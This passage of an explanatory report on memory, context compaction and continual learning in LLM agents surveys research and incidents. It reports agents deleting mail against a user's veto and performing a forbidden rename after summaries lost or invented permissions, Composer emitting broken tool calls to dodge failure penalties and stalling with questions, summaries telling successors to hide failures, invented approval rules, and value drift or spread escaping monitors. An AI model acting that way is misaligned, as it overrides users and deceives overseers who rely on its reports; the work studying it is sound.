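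The summary kept the user's constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the constraint therefore explains many of the deletions, but probably not all of them. In one session shown in the paper, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, and a task description like that conflicts with a reminder of the constraint.

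The same team then tested how well a range of summarizing methods preserve constraints of this kind. They inserted 15 different constraints into long chats, tool-use records and research sessions. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. In real coding sessions, where the constraints came from the original bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6%. On the tool-use records, retention reached about 90% when there were only 10,000 tokens to summarize, but it fell as the history grew.

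*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that losses build up with repeated compaction. Of three rules, an average of about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real users working with agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Task scores barely changed when the researchers varied how early they forced compaction on models with long context windows, so a developer who watches only the score could miss the loss.

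By the previous section's sorting test, the inbox agent was missing a fact after compaction, because any agent given the same summary would have been missing it too. The designers also made a boundary assumption in expecting the user's words to reach the model through the prompt, when compaction had added a step that could lose some of them.

The agent that wrote the summary is a better candidate for a self-model error. It could see the instruction before compaction but left it out of the summary. If it expected another agent with only that summary to delete mail, but expected itself to wait for approval, its model of itself left out its memory. If it missed the danger in both cases, it is just poor at judging summaries.

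### From a withdrawn approval to a forbidden rename

Compaction can also add content. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied whether agents write permissions and rules into their summaries that the record does not support. Each task had a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do, which served as a fixed standard for checking the summary. After compaction, the next instance of the agent (the "successor") received only the system prompt and the summary.

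In one case, Ben Mehta approves a rename at step 1 and withdraws his approval at step 3. When the agent then compacts its history, it writes in the summary that Mehta approved the rename on the condition that it wait until a maintenance window opens. The runtime drops the history, including the withdrawal. The successor reads the summary as its own notes and has nothing to check it against. In two of four runs, it wrongly carries out the rename.

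Chu then restored the same moment and reran the successor with that sentence replaced by neutral filler. The successor made the rename in none of four runs. When Chu left the false approval in and replaced another sentence instead, the successor made the rename in all four. Four runs are very few, and the count with the false approval in place varied between two and four, which shows how much chance is involved. Across two larger sets of replays, removing false approvals cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, though Chu chose to pool those sets after seeing the results. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

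Invented restrictions had less clear effects. In the main test, which Chu had specified in advance, removing the invented restriction reduced the number of runs in which the successor asked for confirmation only from 126 to 119 out of 148, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). False notes therefore do not always affect later behavior, and an unnecessary request for permission is a mild harm.

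Such notes were uncommon. On fresh tasks, two AI readers confirmed false approvals in 0.1% of summaries from one small open-weight model and 1.3% from another. The true rates could be higher, because the readers checked only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. If each summary independently had a 1.3% chance of containing a false approval, an agent that wrote 50 summaries would have a 48% chance of recording at least one. But Chu designed the tasks to make a forbidden action tempting, so ordinary work may produce fewer false approvals.

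The successor in the rename case lacked a fact, and the same summary would have misled any other agent. The mistake made by the agent that wrote the summary is less clear, because it had the withdrawal in its context. The same was true of 18 of the 42 false approvals that Chu traced. Another 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything. These look like ordinary errors of reading and summarizing, but they become dangerous because the next instance treats the result as a record.

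### The agent's own words as evidence

An agent with a memory can grow more confident without learning anything if it treats its own earlier guess as an independent finding. This can happen because a note rarely shows whether the agent observed its content or inferred it. In Chu's development tasks, most invented restrictions followed the agent's own earlier reasoning that an action probably needed approval. The reasoning entered the summary as a requirement, and the successor could not tell that it began as a guess.

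In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agents ordered stock by email, set prices and sent a second agent to fill the machine. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the model saw only the latest 30,000 at any step, so it could also save notes in three kinds of storage. The researchers ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for one human who played for five hours. But its results varied widely, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

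Derailed runs usually began with a mistake about the world. An agent assumed on the morning of a delivery that the goods had already arrived, but they were due later that day. When a second agent reported that it could not find them, the first began trying to solve a problem that did not exist. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the business had failed and emailed a notice of closure, which had no effect in the simulation. When the daily fee was charged again, the agent cited the closure as fact, concluded that someone was stealing from it and reported the theft to the FBI. It responded to later prompts to continue by insisting that the business was dead.

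Forgetting does not explain these collapses well. Across nine models, the average day an agent's memory filled up barely correlated with the average day its sales stopped (0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a 10,000-token one. The longer memory may have kept more of the agent's own mistakes in context, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

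The false closure started with a missing fact about deliveries. The later steps are harder to classify because the agent treated its own announcement as something that had happened in the world. Whether that was a self-model error depends on whether the agent would have believed the same announcement from another shopkeeper. A run by o3-mini is a stronger candidate for a self-model error. That agent stopped calling its tools in the required format and instead wrote that it would move on to the next day. It kept failing this way for about 1,300 messages. It seems to have lost track of which of its outputs were actions and which were only text, though it may just have been copying the pattern of its recent messages.

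### The shop in the office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an agent on a real business instead of a simulated one. For about a month in 2025, Claudius, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It kept notes on balances and plans because the full history would not fit in its context window. It lost money and did not reliably learn from its mistakes. For example, after staff pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

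On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with a person who did not exist, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon Simpsons family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blazer and a tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it became alarmed and tried to email the company's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff and went back to normal work.

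The agent trusted its false note about the meeting, which seems to have helped end the confusion in this case. The promised delivery is closer to a self-model error, because Claudius predicted that it would do something it had no body to do. Its instructions included the facts that it was a digital agent and that humans would do the physical work, so a missing fact is a poor explanation. It might have correctly judged that another digital agent could not carry a box across an office. It may also have slipped into playing a human shop owner, without any settled belief about itself. Anthropic did not find out what triggered the episode.

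Claudius did better in the later phase described in Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. This phase introduced newer models, customer records, an inventory that always displayed what each item had cost, and a rule that the agent must check prices and delivery times before answering. The inventory and the checks supplied facts that the agent would otherwise have had to remember, but Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so it is unclear how much each helped. Claudius was still easy to mislead. A staff member persuaded it, with no evidence, that a vote had made a colleague its chief executive.

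Newer simulations are harder, so their scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulation of a full year, with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. The designers estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. In an August 2026 contest between rival machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents manage a network of machines, four of five agents did worse than a simple rule-based program. These results show that long-run management is still difficult, but they give little evidence of why, since pricing, bargaining and planning all affect the balance.

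### Which agent, and how much room is left?

Some tests ask directly whether an agent keeps a stable picture of itself. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, start an agent *N* times from the same description, ask it who it is each time, and compute the share of answers that match an expected self-description *r*:

$$\mathcal{I}=\max_r\frac{\#\{j:\ d(I_j,r)\leq\delta\}}{N}$$

Here $I_j$ is the answer in run *j*, *d* is its distance from *r*, $\delta$ is the largest distance that counts as a match, and # is the number of matching runs. Four other scores measure recall within a session, agreement between answers to reworded questions, stability across sessions, and recovery after a disturbance.

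GPT-4o-mini scored zero on the identity measure in all five experiments, so it never reliably gave its assigned name and role. Perrier and Bennett note that a less strict matching rule might have produced scores above zero. One experiment compared an agent that retrieved stored memories with one that did not. Both had perfect scores for stability across sessions, but the agent without retrieval made better plans, so remembering more did not by itself make the agent more competent. The model is old, and forgetting a name from a prompt is a failure to use a fact, which does not show that the agent mispredicts what will happen to its own memory or hardware.

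Agents also misjudge how much of their context they have used. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) reports that models estimated the size of long transcripts poorly, and that a running display of actual usage corrected the error. *Context Language Models* (2026) likewise found that giving models a token count partway through the text improved their estimates. Since a plain number fixes the error, these agents seem to be missing information, and they would probably misjudge another agent's transcript just as badly.

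The mistake still affects what they do. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses "context anxiety" to describe models giving up on a problem because they expect to run out of room. Models that showed context anxiety overestimated the tokens they would need by about 24%, while models that attempted the problem without showing it underestimated by 19%. The paper suggests that the overestimate is self-fulfilling, because a model that quits early never learns that it had enough room.

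*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) found something similar when models chose when to compact their context. When told to consider compacting only once the context was 85% full, most waited until close to that point. Without that instruction, Kimi's median first compaction came at 29% of a 128,000-token budget, down from about 84%. Anthropic's Opus almost never compacted with the instruction, but did so at a median of 16% without it.

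Wang and colleagues found that summaries of short histories keep more of the user's constraints, so compacting early may help. But an agent that compacts early also compacts more often, and it loses rules as compactions accumulate. Which effect is larger will depend on how long the agent runs.

### Can stored beliefs change an agent's values?

The failures described so far concern particular facts and permissions. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory could also change what an agent in effect values. He expects companies to build agents that learn at work because they will be more useful. A worker who could not form new memories might follow written instructions, but would never pick up the subtleties of a job.

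Herd then argues that an agent's beliefs determine how its values apply. If an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people stores the conclusion that some AI systems are people, the same principles will cover those systems. It might then refuse an order to delete another agent, even though it would have carried out that order a week earlier with the same weights. Herd thinks developers will struggle to prevent this, because memories that shift values are hard to separate from useful ones. A belief about who counts as a person can enter memory in the same way as a belief about where to file a report.

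Herd's claim is about effective values, the ones an observer would infer from an agent's conduct, so it applies even if the change comes from ordinary learning. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug because she discovers it is toxic has not changed her values in the usual sense, but her conduct has changed. Someone who approved an agent based on its behavior in tests has reason to care about a later change in that behavior, whatever its source. Herd also accepts that the change could be for the better, since an agent that reflects on its beliefs may become more coherent.

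His evidence was thin, as he acknowledges. It consisted mainly of reports of chatbots that began to claim self-awareness, perhaps partly because of stored memories, and he knew of no agent at the time with the kind of self-directed memory that concerned him. Agents such as Eko, which keeps a file of its own knowledge and beliefs, now come close. The compaction experiments support part of his case, since stored text changed the agents' behavior while their weights stayed fixed. Behavior can also change without an agent acquiring a new belief, a possibility he does not stress. In 30 of 100 sessions, the inbox agent went from respecting a user's veto to ignoring it, mostly after losing a sentence. None of these experiments shows values drifting gradually over weeks.

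Herd's scenario need not involve a self-model error, because an agent could foresee that a stored belief will change its conduct and store it anyway. The agent would make such an error if it assured its user that it would apply the same standards next month without considering how its notes might change those standards.

### Training agents to remember

A natural reply is that agents can learn to look after their memories. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If a task continues across a compaction, the score depends partly on what the summary kept, so training favors useful summaries. An agent could therefore acquire the practical benefits of a bridge hypothesis as a habit, without an explicit theory of its own memory.

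OpenAI already includes compaction in some of its reinforcement learning, with mixed results so far, according to company reports that Chu relays. In one case, a successor followed task restrictions that its predecessor had made up. In another report, OpenAI flagged summaries in which a model instructed the next instance to hide failures or invent missing data without disclosing it. These made up 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. The company says better grading of the model's conduct lowered the rate in later training runs. So training can reduce the problem if developers look for it and score it.

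That condition matters because an agent can lose rules without its task score falling. If an agent earns full marks for working code whether or not it kept the instruction to leave a certain folder alone, training does little to teach it to keep that instruction. Training may even favor dropping the instruction, since space in the summary is limited. To teach an agent to keep constraints, developers would have to include tasks where forgetting one lowers the score, and some of those tasks should run through many compactions.

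Changes outside the model have produced clearer measured gains. The system prompt for Chu's agents included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one that explained where requirements come from cut the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on fresh tasks, and the agents still asked for the approvals they needed at about the same rate. Wang and colleagues built a separate extractor that copies the user's constraints from the conversation and appends them to every summary. It kept over 90% of constraints in all three kinds of session, and the models then followed them 93% to 96% of the time.

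These repairs work best on information that someone can identify in advance, such as an approval or a user's instruction. They help less with a false belief that the agent formed itself and saved among hundreds of true ones. Luo and colleagues describe methods that check memories against results from the outside world instead of relying on the model's own review. Such a check would have shown that the shop recorded as closed was still open. But Ding and colleagues, who surveyed 435 works on persistent agents, found that researchers have concentrated far more on storing and retrieving state than on governing it or recovering from errors. They call validation, which checks a note before it enters memory, the "missing gate", and they rate rollback, which would undo a bad note and what followed from it, as the rarest capability.

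## What changes when an agent keeps learning after deployment?

An agent's notes change what its model reads but not the model itself. If developers keep training the model on its experience after release, the weights change too, and with them how the model reads, reasons and chooses, even in situations that no note mentions. AIXI's policy is fixed, but the environment of an agent that keeps learning this way continually changes the agent's policy.

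### The learning loop

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models on its users' reactions. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the training signal with simple numbers: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Training on this reward teaches the model to keep quiet about less promising edits. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but the loop is the same:

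1. The current weights choose the actions.
2. Users react, and Cursor records their reactions as data.
3. Training shifts the weights towards actions that earned high rewards.
4. The new weights choose the next actions, and so determine which reactions Cursor can record next.

The third step follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

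Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's action, *R* is the reward and *J* is the average reward. The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ to raise *J*. The estimate is valid only for actions chosen by the weights now in training, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to get fresh data. In September 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

This formula makes a small Cartesian assumption by treating the distribution *P* of situations as independent of the weights, although an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code in the model's later input. The error is probably minor for short suggestions, because each new batch of data comes from the current code. An agent that spends weeks rewriting a project has far more influence over what it later learns from. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues note in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating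 Trajectories* (2026) that this influence can work through users who respond to the agent's output, or through the agent's own choice of what to look at next.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, suggests edits, reads files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version of the agent as often as every five hours. At first, the training pipeline discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

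Jackson and colleagues describe these requests as deliberate, but training could produce them without foresight. Under Tab's numbers, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of acceptance earns −0.15 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Broken requests never reach the trainer, so training doesn't discourage them, and they can become more likely as honest attempts become less likely. The problem came from the designers' boundary assumption that the agent's actions would affect its score but not which examples reached the trainer. They fixed this by including broken requests as negative examples.

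Jackson and colleagues also found a simpler flaw in the reward. Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. They argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests, so each attempted cheat works like a bug report. That depends on the reward capturing what users want. If a user accepts a patch that hides a bug, the cheat goes unreported.

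### A planner that expects to stay the same

Suppose a coding agent faces one bug today and a different one tomorrow, and tries to maximize its total reward under Tab's numbers. Today it can make a careful repair, which users accept 60% of the time, or a quick patch, which they accept 80% of the time. Tomorrow, users will still accept a careful repair 60% of the time, but a quick patch only 10% of the time. The agent currently makes careful repairs by habit. For simplicity, assume that tonight's training turns whatever it does today into its habit for tomorrow.

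| Choice today | Reward today | Forecast for tomorrow | Actual average tomorrow | Forecast total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful repair | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Quick patch | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

A planner that treats its policy as fixed assumes it will make a careful repair tomorrow whatever it does today. It therefore chooses the patch, expecting 0.90, and gets 0.40. This is a self-model error because the planner knew every acceptance rate and its only omission was its own learning.

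The same assumption can make an agent avoid useful practice, because a planner that expects to stay the same leaves out the benefit of improving. If users would accept an unfamiliar kind of edit only 20% of the time, trying one today has an expected value of -0.05. If training on the result raised tomorrow's acceptance rate to 60%, the attempt's expected value over the two days would be 0.30.

AIXI would avoid part of this trouble because it plans on having seen more by tomorrow, so it can value an action for the information it brings. Its plans would still leave out the effect of tonight's training on its policy.

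In real training, one choice hardly changes the weights. Jackson and colleagues write that the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches. However, many copies of an agent share the same weights and tend to choose alike, and their choices together make up the batch. A copy that considers only its own negligible influence would therefore underestimate how much the shared policy affects training.

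Being able to foresee how training will change it would not always make an agent safer, because the agent could act to protect a habit that its developers want to remove.

### Why an embedded learner may never finish

The loop would settle if a capable agent eventually learned all it needed, but according to the *big world hypothesis*, that may not happen. The world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn one fixed solution that is best everywhere, and should keep adapting instead. Similarly, a driver who can remember only one city's streets does best to replace her mental map whenever she moves to another city.

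Earlier work on the hypothesis limited the agent by hand, for example by capping its memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit from the agent's place inside its world. It defines a *universal-local environment*, which has an unlimited number of cells, each holding one of a few symbols. "Universal" means that the environment's dynamics can carry out any computation, and "local" means that each cell's next value depends only on a small neighborhood, under the same rule everywhere. The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its eight neighbors.

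An agent in such a world is a machine made from a finite patch of cells. Some cells hold its input *x*, some hold its output *y*, and others hold its internal state $\theta$. At each turn, it computes

$$y=\pi(x;\theta),\qquad \theta'=u(x;\theta)$$

where $\pi$ is its policy and *u* is the rule by which it learns. The environment's own dynamics carry out both steps.

Such an agent is always smaller than its world because it occupies a finite patch of an unlimited environment. Ten two-color cells have 1,024 possible states. If the input never changes, an agent with those cells must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, while the grid around it can run computations that never repeat. Adding cells delays the repetition but doesn't prevent it.

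The same limit applies to prediction. In the Game of Life, a cell's value one step ahead depends on 9 cells, two steps ahead on 25 and ten steps ahead on 441. A forecast far enough ahead needs more information than the agent can hold. Demski and Garrabrant add that a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the whole agent.

Lewandowski and colleagues' model represents the agent's size better than its exposure to damage. They prove that their machine is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learner with inputs and outputs, but the proof assumes that the outside world can affect the machine's internal state only through its input cells. Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent, Emmy, has no such clear boundary.

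To measure continual adaptation, Lewandowski and colleagues propose *interactivity*:

$$\mathbb{I}_T=K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1})$$

Here *b* is the record of the agent's inputs and outputs, and $K(\cdot)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints a given record. In the second term, the program also receives the past record as input. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future is simple to describe even without the past record. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores close to zero because its past does not help to predict its future. If describing the next *T* steps takes 1,000 bits without the past record and 300 bits with it, the score is 700.

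No program can compute *K* in general, so the practical version compares the prediction errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. The paper proves that the best achievable score rises with an agent's capacity, and that an agent seeking a high score does worse if it stops learning.

The second result depends heavily on the goal. A frozen predictor matches its frozen copy, so its score is zero by definition. An agent that manages a shop in a stable market might lose little by keeping its weights fixed for a year. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their score and general adaptive ability is speculative.

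In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor was trained to forecast these actions, and a policy network was trained to produce actions that the predictor could learn to forecast but could not yet forecast. Policies built from deep networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, failed to sustain their scores, and their actions had no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which lack ReLU units, kept adapting. Their actions formed a shifting wave that a fixed predictor could forecast only briefly. Adding layers raised the score substantially, while widening them raised it only slightly.

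These networks had at most four layers and looked ten steps ahead. The training method multiplies these into an effective depth of up to 40, and the paper notes that the resulting instability could partly explain why the nonlinear networks failed. The experiments therefore give little evidence about large language models. They do show that an agent's own learning can keep its data changing, since nothing else changed what these agents observed.

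### Three ways an agent's values could change

Learning after release could also change an agent's goals and values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Rohan Subramani and colleagues, 2026), the third post in the sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes three ways this could happen. Each is an ordinary training problem if it would remain even when people selected all the training data and the agent could not influence that data.

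One risk is that developers lose control over how a model generalizes. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct and add material that keeps the model aligned. After release, much of the training comes from the job itself, and the objective becomes doing that job well. Subramani and colleagues compare this to people who become less honest about their time when their pay depends on billable hours. Training can also affect other behavior in unexpected ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often, and another in which training on narrow misbehavior made a model misbehave more broadly.

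Damage from bad examples after deployment is mostly an ordinary training problem, because the same examples would do the same damage before release. Embeddedness matters when the agent's own actions produce the examples it learns from. For instance, an agent that learns to flatter may attract customers who enjoy flattery, and then learn from them.

The next route is *value systematization*, Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as people do when they start from everyday moral intuitions and become utilitarians. This can lead to wider concern for animals or to values almost everyone would find atrocious. Subramani and colleagues expect agents to reflect on their goals when those goals conflict, when developers ask them to, when human preferences give no clear answer, or when they change their minds about what exists,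 though they acknowledge that several other researchers disagree about reflection. If agents do reflect, one that keeps learning can carry its conclusions forward, while an episodic model discards them.

Conflicts between helpfulness and honesty also arise in ordinary training, but a change in what the agent believes exists is specifically an embeddedness problem. Demski and Garrabrant list it under embedded world-models as an *ontological crisis*. For example, an agent that values conscious welfare might later conclude that consciousness does not exist. It could keep valuing the everyday idea of consciousness, transfer the value to something else, or decide that nothing matters. AIXI never faces this choice because it receives its reward as a number, regardless of what it believes about the world.

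Values could also spread between instances through shared memories or shared weight updates. Some chatbot personas have already spread indirectly between models by encouraging users to post prompts that recreate them elsewhere. Shared storage would remove the need for a human intermediary. Alex Mallen, whose argument Subramani and colleagues adopt, expects values that lead an instance to seek long-term influence to spread most readily, because they also give it a reason to pass them on.

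When an agent keeps learning after deployment, its output helps to make its successors, so embeddedness is central. Suppose one instance writes a note in a shared memory and nine others repeat it. An instance that counts these as ten independent findings makes a self-model error. But an instance that deliberately spreads its values may have an accurate model of itself, in which case the problem is its goals.

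The three routes could compound. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* describes an agent that picks up a bad goal in one kind of situation, turns it into a lasting aim through reflection, and then passes it on. So far, only an argument and some analogies support the full chain, and the post describes current models as very weak continual learners.

A reader objected that the list omits wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. This is a classic embeddedness problem because the agent must be able to reach its reward mechanism. An author agreed that wireheading deserved a mention and that continual learning makes it more likely. But the author considered it less central because an agent can learn continually without access to its reward.

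### Why readable updates are easier to contain

Subramani and colleagues consider all these risks much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque. Updates are *unbounded* if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, and *opaque* if people cannot read what has changed. Both properties come in degrees. Weight updates tend to be opaque and text updates readable, although researchers may find ways to interpret some weight changes.

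Suppose an agent concludes that its operator's rules apply only on weekdays. If it keeps its lessons in a text file, a monitor can find the sentence that says so, check whether other instances have copied it, and delete it. A filter can inspect what the agent saved as well as its inputs. If the agent has drifted too far, the operator can delete the whole file and return to the tested model. If the lesson is instead spread across billions of weights, there is no sentence for a monitor to find, and removing the lesson may mean discarding everything else the agent learned in that period.

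Storing what an agent learns as readable text helps only if someone reads it. The false approvals Chu describes were in plain English, and the next instance still acted on them. Subramani and colleagues note that text may be worse in one way, because if everything an agent has learned is in files, another instance can copy its personality without stealing any weights. They still worry more about opaque shared memories.

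Competition could push companies away from the safer design. Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the public, especially if agents with readable updates can do most office work. But readable updates may not be enough for hard research. Steven Byrnes, whom they quote, doubts that language models can do open-ended learning, but thinks it would require changing the weights. Companies might therefore use agents with opaque updates internally and release tested snapshots. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the sequence, recommends work that makes text-based learning more attractive by comparison.

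Continual learning may also help alignment. Monitors can inspect an agent's stored memories as well as its latest actions and reasoning. Developers could train on a failure soon after it appears, which may correct it better than adding another line to the system prompt. However, Subramani and colleagues are unsure whether methods that teach skills will also teach good conduct. An agent that remembers what it did could explain itself better, provided it is honest. Subramani and colleagues also mention automated safety research as a possible benefit.

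Better explanations matter especially for self-model errors, because an agent whose earlier reasoning is no longer in its context has to guess why it acted. A detailed record gives it evidence about itself.

### Testing a system that will not stay still

A company that tests a model before release usually assumes that it is testing the system people will use. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, argues that many evaluation and alignment techniques depend on a single static base model. Pacchiardi and colleagues express the difference with a state $z_{s,t}$, which includes the system's memories and weights after turn *t* of session *s*. The system draws its answer to a query *x* from

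$$p(\cdot\mid z_{s,t},x)$$

For a frozen system, *z* never changes, so one round of tests applies to every user. A continual learner may answer the same question differently next month, and differently for each customer if each has a separate copy.

Cursor tests each new Composer version for significant regressions before release. This catches sudden damage, but slow drift is harder to detect. Suppose each update lowers some safety score by 0.1%, too little for a comparison with the previous version to detect. With an update every five hours, there would be 144 updates in 30 days, and the score would fall by about 13%. Comparing each version with the original as well would reveal the decline, provided the tests measured the right thing.

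Memory could also make an agent harder to audit. Auditors can test a model in thousands of invented situations, but Subramani and colleagues expect it to be much harder to invent months of realistic experience in which earlier events lead to later ones. Testing at regular intervals after release would help, but it would be expensive. Learning also weakens safeguards that depend on keeping dangerous material out of the original training data, because an agent may pick it up later, for example from a malicious user who supplies it in harmless-looking pieces.

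Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns. Evaluators would run many copies through long simulated deployments, pause their learning at intervals and measure what each can do and tends to do. They would then train a monitor to forecast how a deployed copy will change. For example, a medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations might become worse at reasoning about patient privacy, and the monitor should flag this before it happens.

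Forecasts of this kind may fail if small differences grow. Suppose two copies start 0.001 apart on some scale, and each update multiplies the gap by 1.1. After 73 updates, the gap is over 1. If each update multiplies it by 0.9 instead, the copies converge. A learning system may also have several stable patterns of behavior, including bad ones that never appear in simulation. Finding one example would prove that either problem exists, but failing to find one, even over many runs, doesn't prove that it is absent.

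Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend designing learning rules that shrink such gaps, limiting how much experience an agent can absorb between checks, and pausing or reversing learning when forecasts become unreliable. They also warn that rewarding curiosity makes a system more sensitive to small differences. This warning is in tension with Lewandowski and colleagues' proposal to use interactivity as an extra reward, which they expect to encourage exploration much as curiosity rewards do. Pacchiardi and colleagues' position paper does not test the proposed monitors, so it is unknown how often real systems diverge like this.

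### Weight updates in use by late 2026

By late 2026, text memory was common in products, but learning through weight updates was rare. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory features as widely used and weight changes after deployment as under research. Cursor is the clearest documented exception. In 2025, Jain called its approach unusual because most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labelers, and released a new model every few months. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents a similar training loop for developers who want to build their own.

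Even Cursor's models are a borderline case. People designed the reward, and the company tests each version of Composer and releases it only if the results are good. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count a provider's release of new versions as continual learning, because it lacks continuous, autonomous adaptation. Composer's releases come every five hours and are trained on the previous version's work, so they fall somewhere between ordinary version releases and the unbounded learner in the forecasts.

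Laboratories were working on more automatic methods. On 27 October 2026, Google Research published a "sleep" framework, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. The model stops taking input at scheduled times, moves what it learned during use into spare long-term weights, and then trains on examples it generates itself. In one test, it learned to translate new languages and forgot almost nothing of those it had learned earlier. The architecture stays fixed, and people set the training rules. The framework was a research result, and no product had been announced.

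The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a preprint from six American universities, posted on 16 November 2026, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them using ordinary code, with training tools switched off. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test a change before submitting or withdrawing it. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but in most sessions it submitted no edit. Nobody had independently replicated the result. Each session began from the original weights, so improvements did not build up. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. A model breaking its own weights resembles the anvil accident, but a lack of skill is enough to explain it here, and restoring the original weights repairs the damage.

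## What changes when an agent can act on the computers that run it?

Few agents can edit their own weights, but many can edit nearly everything else they depend on. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on its own servers, out of the agent's reach. The rest of the agent, called the runtime, runs on a computer the agent controls, called the host. If the agent has a shell, a program that passes typed commands to the operating system, it can do most of what a person at the keyboard could do.

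### What lies within reach

OpenClaw, the software in the inbox accident, keeps an agent's persona, instructions and memory in ordinary text files on the host. According to Shapira and colleagues, by default it also prompts the agent every 30 minutes to follow a checklist in another text file there.

| Within reach | An ordinary action | What can happen to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Stopping programs that hang | The command also stops the runtime |
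| Disk | Saving downloads and logs | The disk fills up and the agent can't save notes |
| Configuration | Changing a setting | The runtime refuses to start |
| Credentials | Replacing a password or key | The agent loses its email or its access to the model |
| Memory and instruction files | Adding a rule | The file passes a size limit (20,000 characters by default in OpenClaw), and the model sees only part of it |
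| Scheduler | Setting up a repeated check | The job keeps running after the task is over |

The operating system does not mark the agent's process or memory file as belonging to the agent. The process is one of many in a list, and the memory file is one among thousands. To avoid damaging itself, the agent needs a belief about which process and files are its own. That belief is a practical version of a bridge hypothesis.

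### From a clean-up to a shutdown

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, gave agents up to 24 hours to improve on the methods of published machine-learning papers. In one trial, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 noticed duplicate Python processes on its machine and decided to end them all and start fresh. Its first command was malformed, because it picked out user names where the program needed process numbers. The other was `taskkill //F //IM python.exe`, an ordinary Windows command, which works as follows:

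1. The model writes the command as text, and the runtime passes it to the shell.
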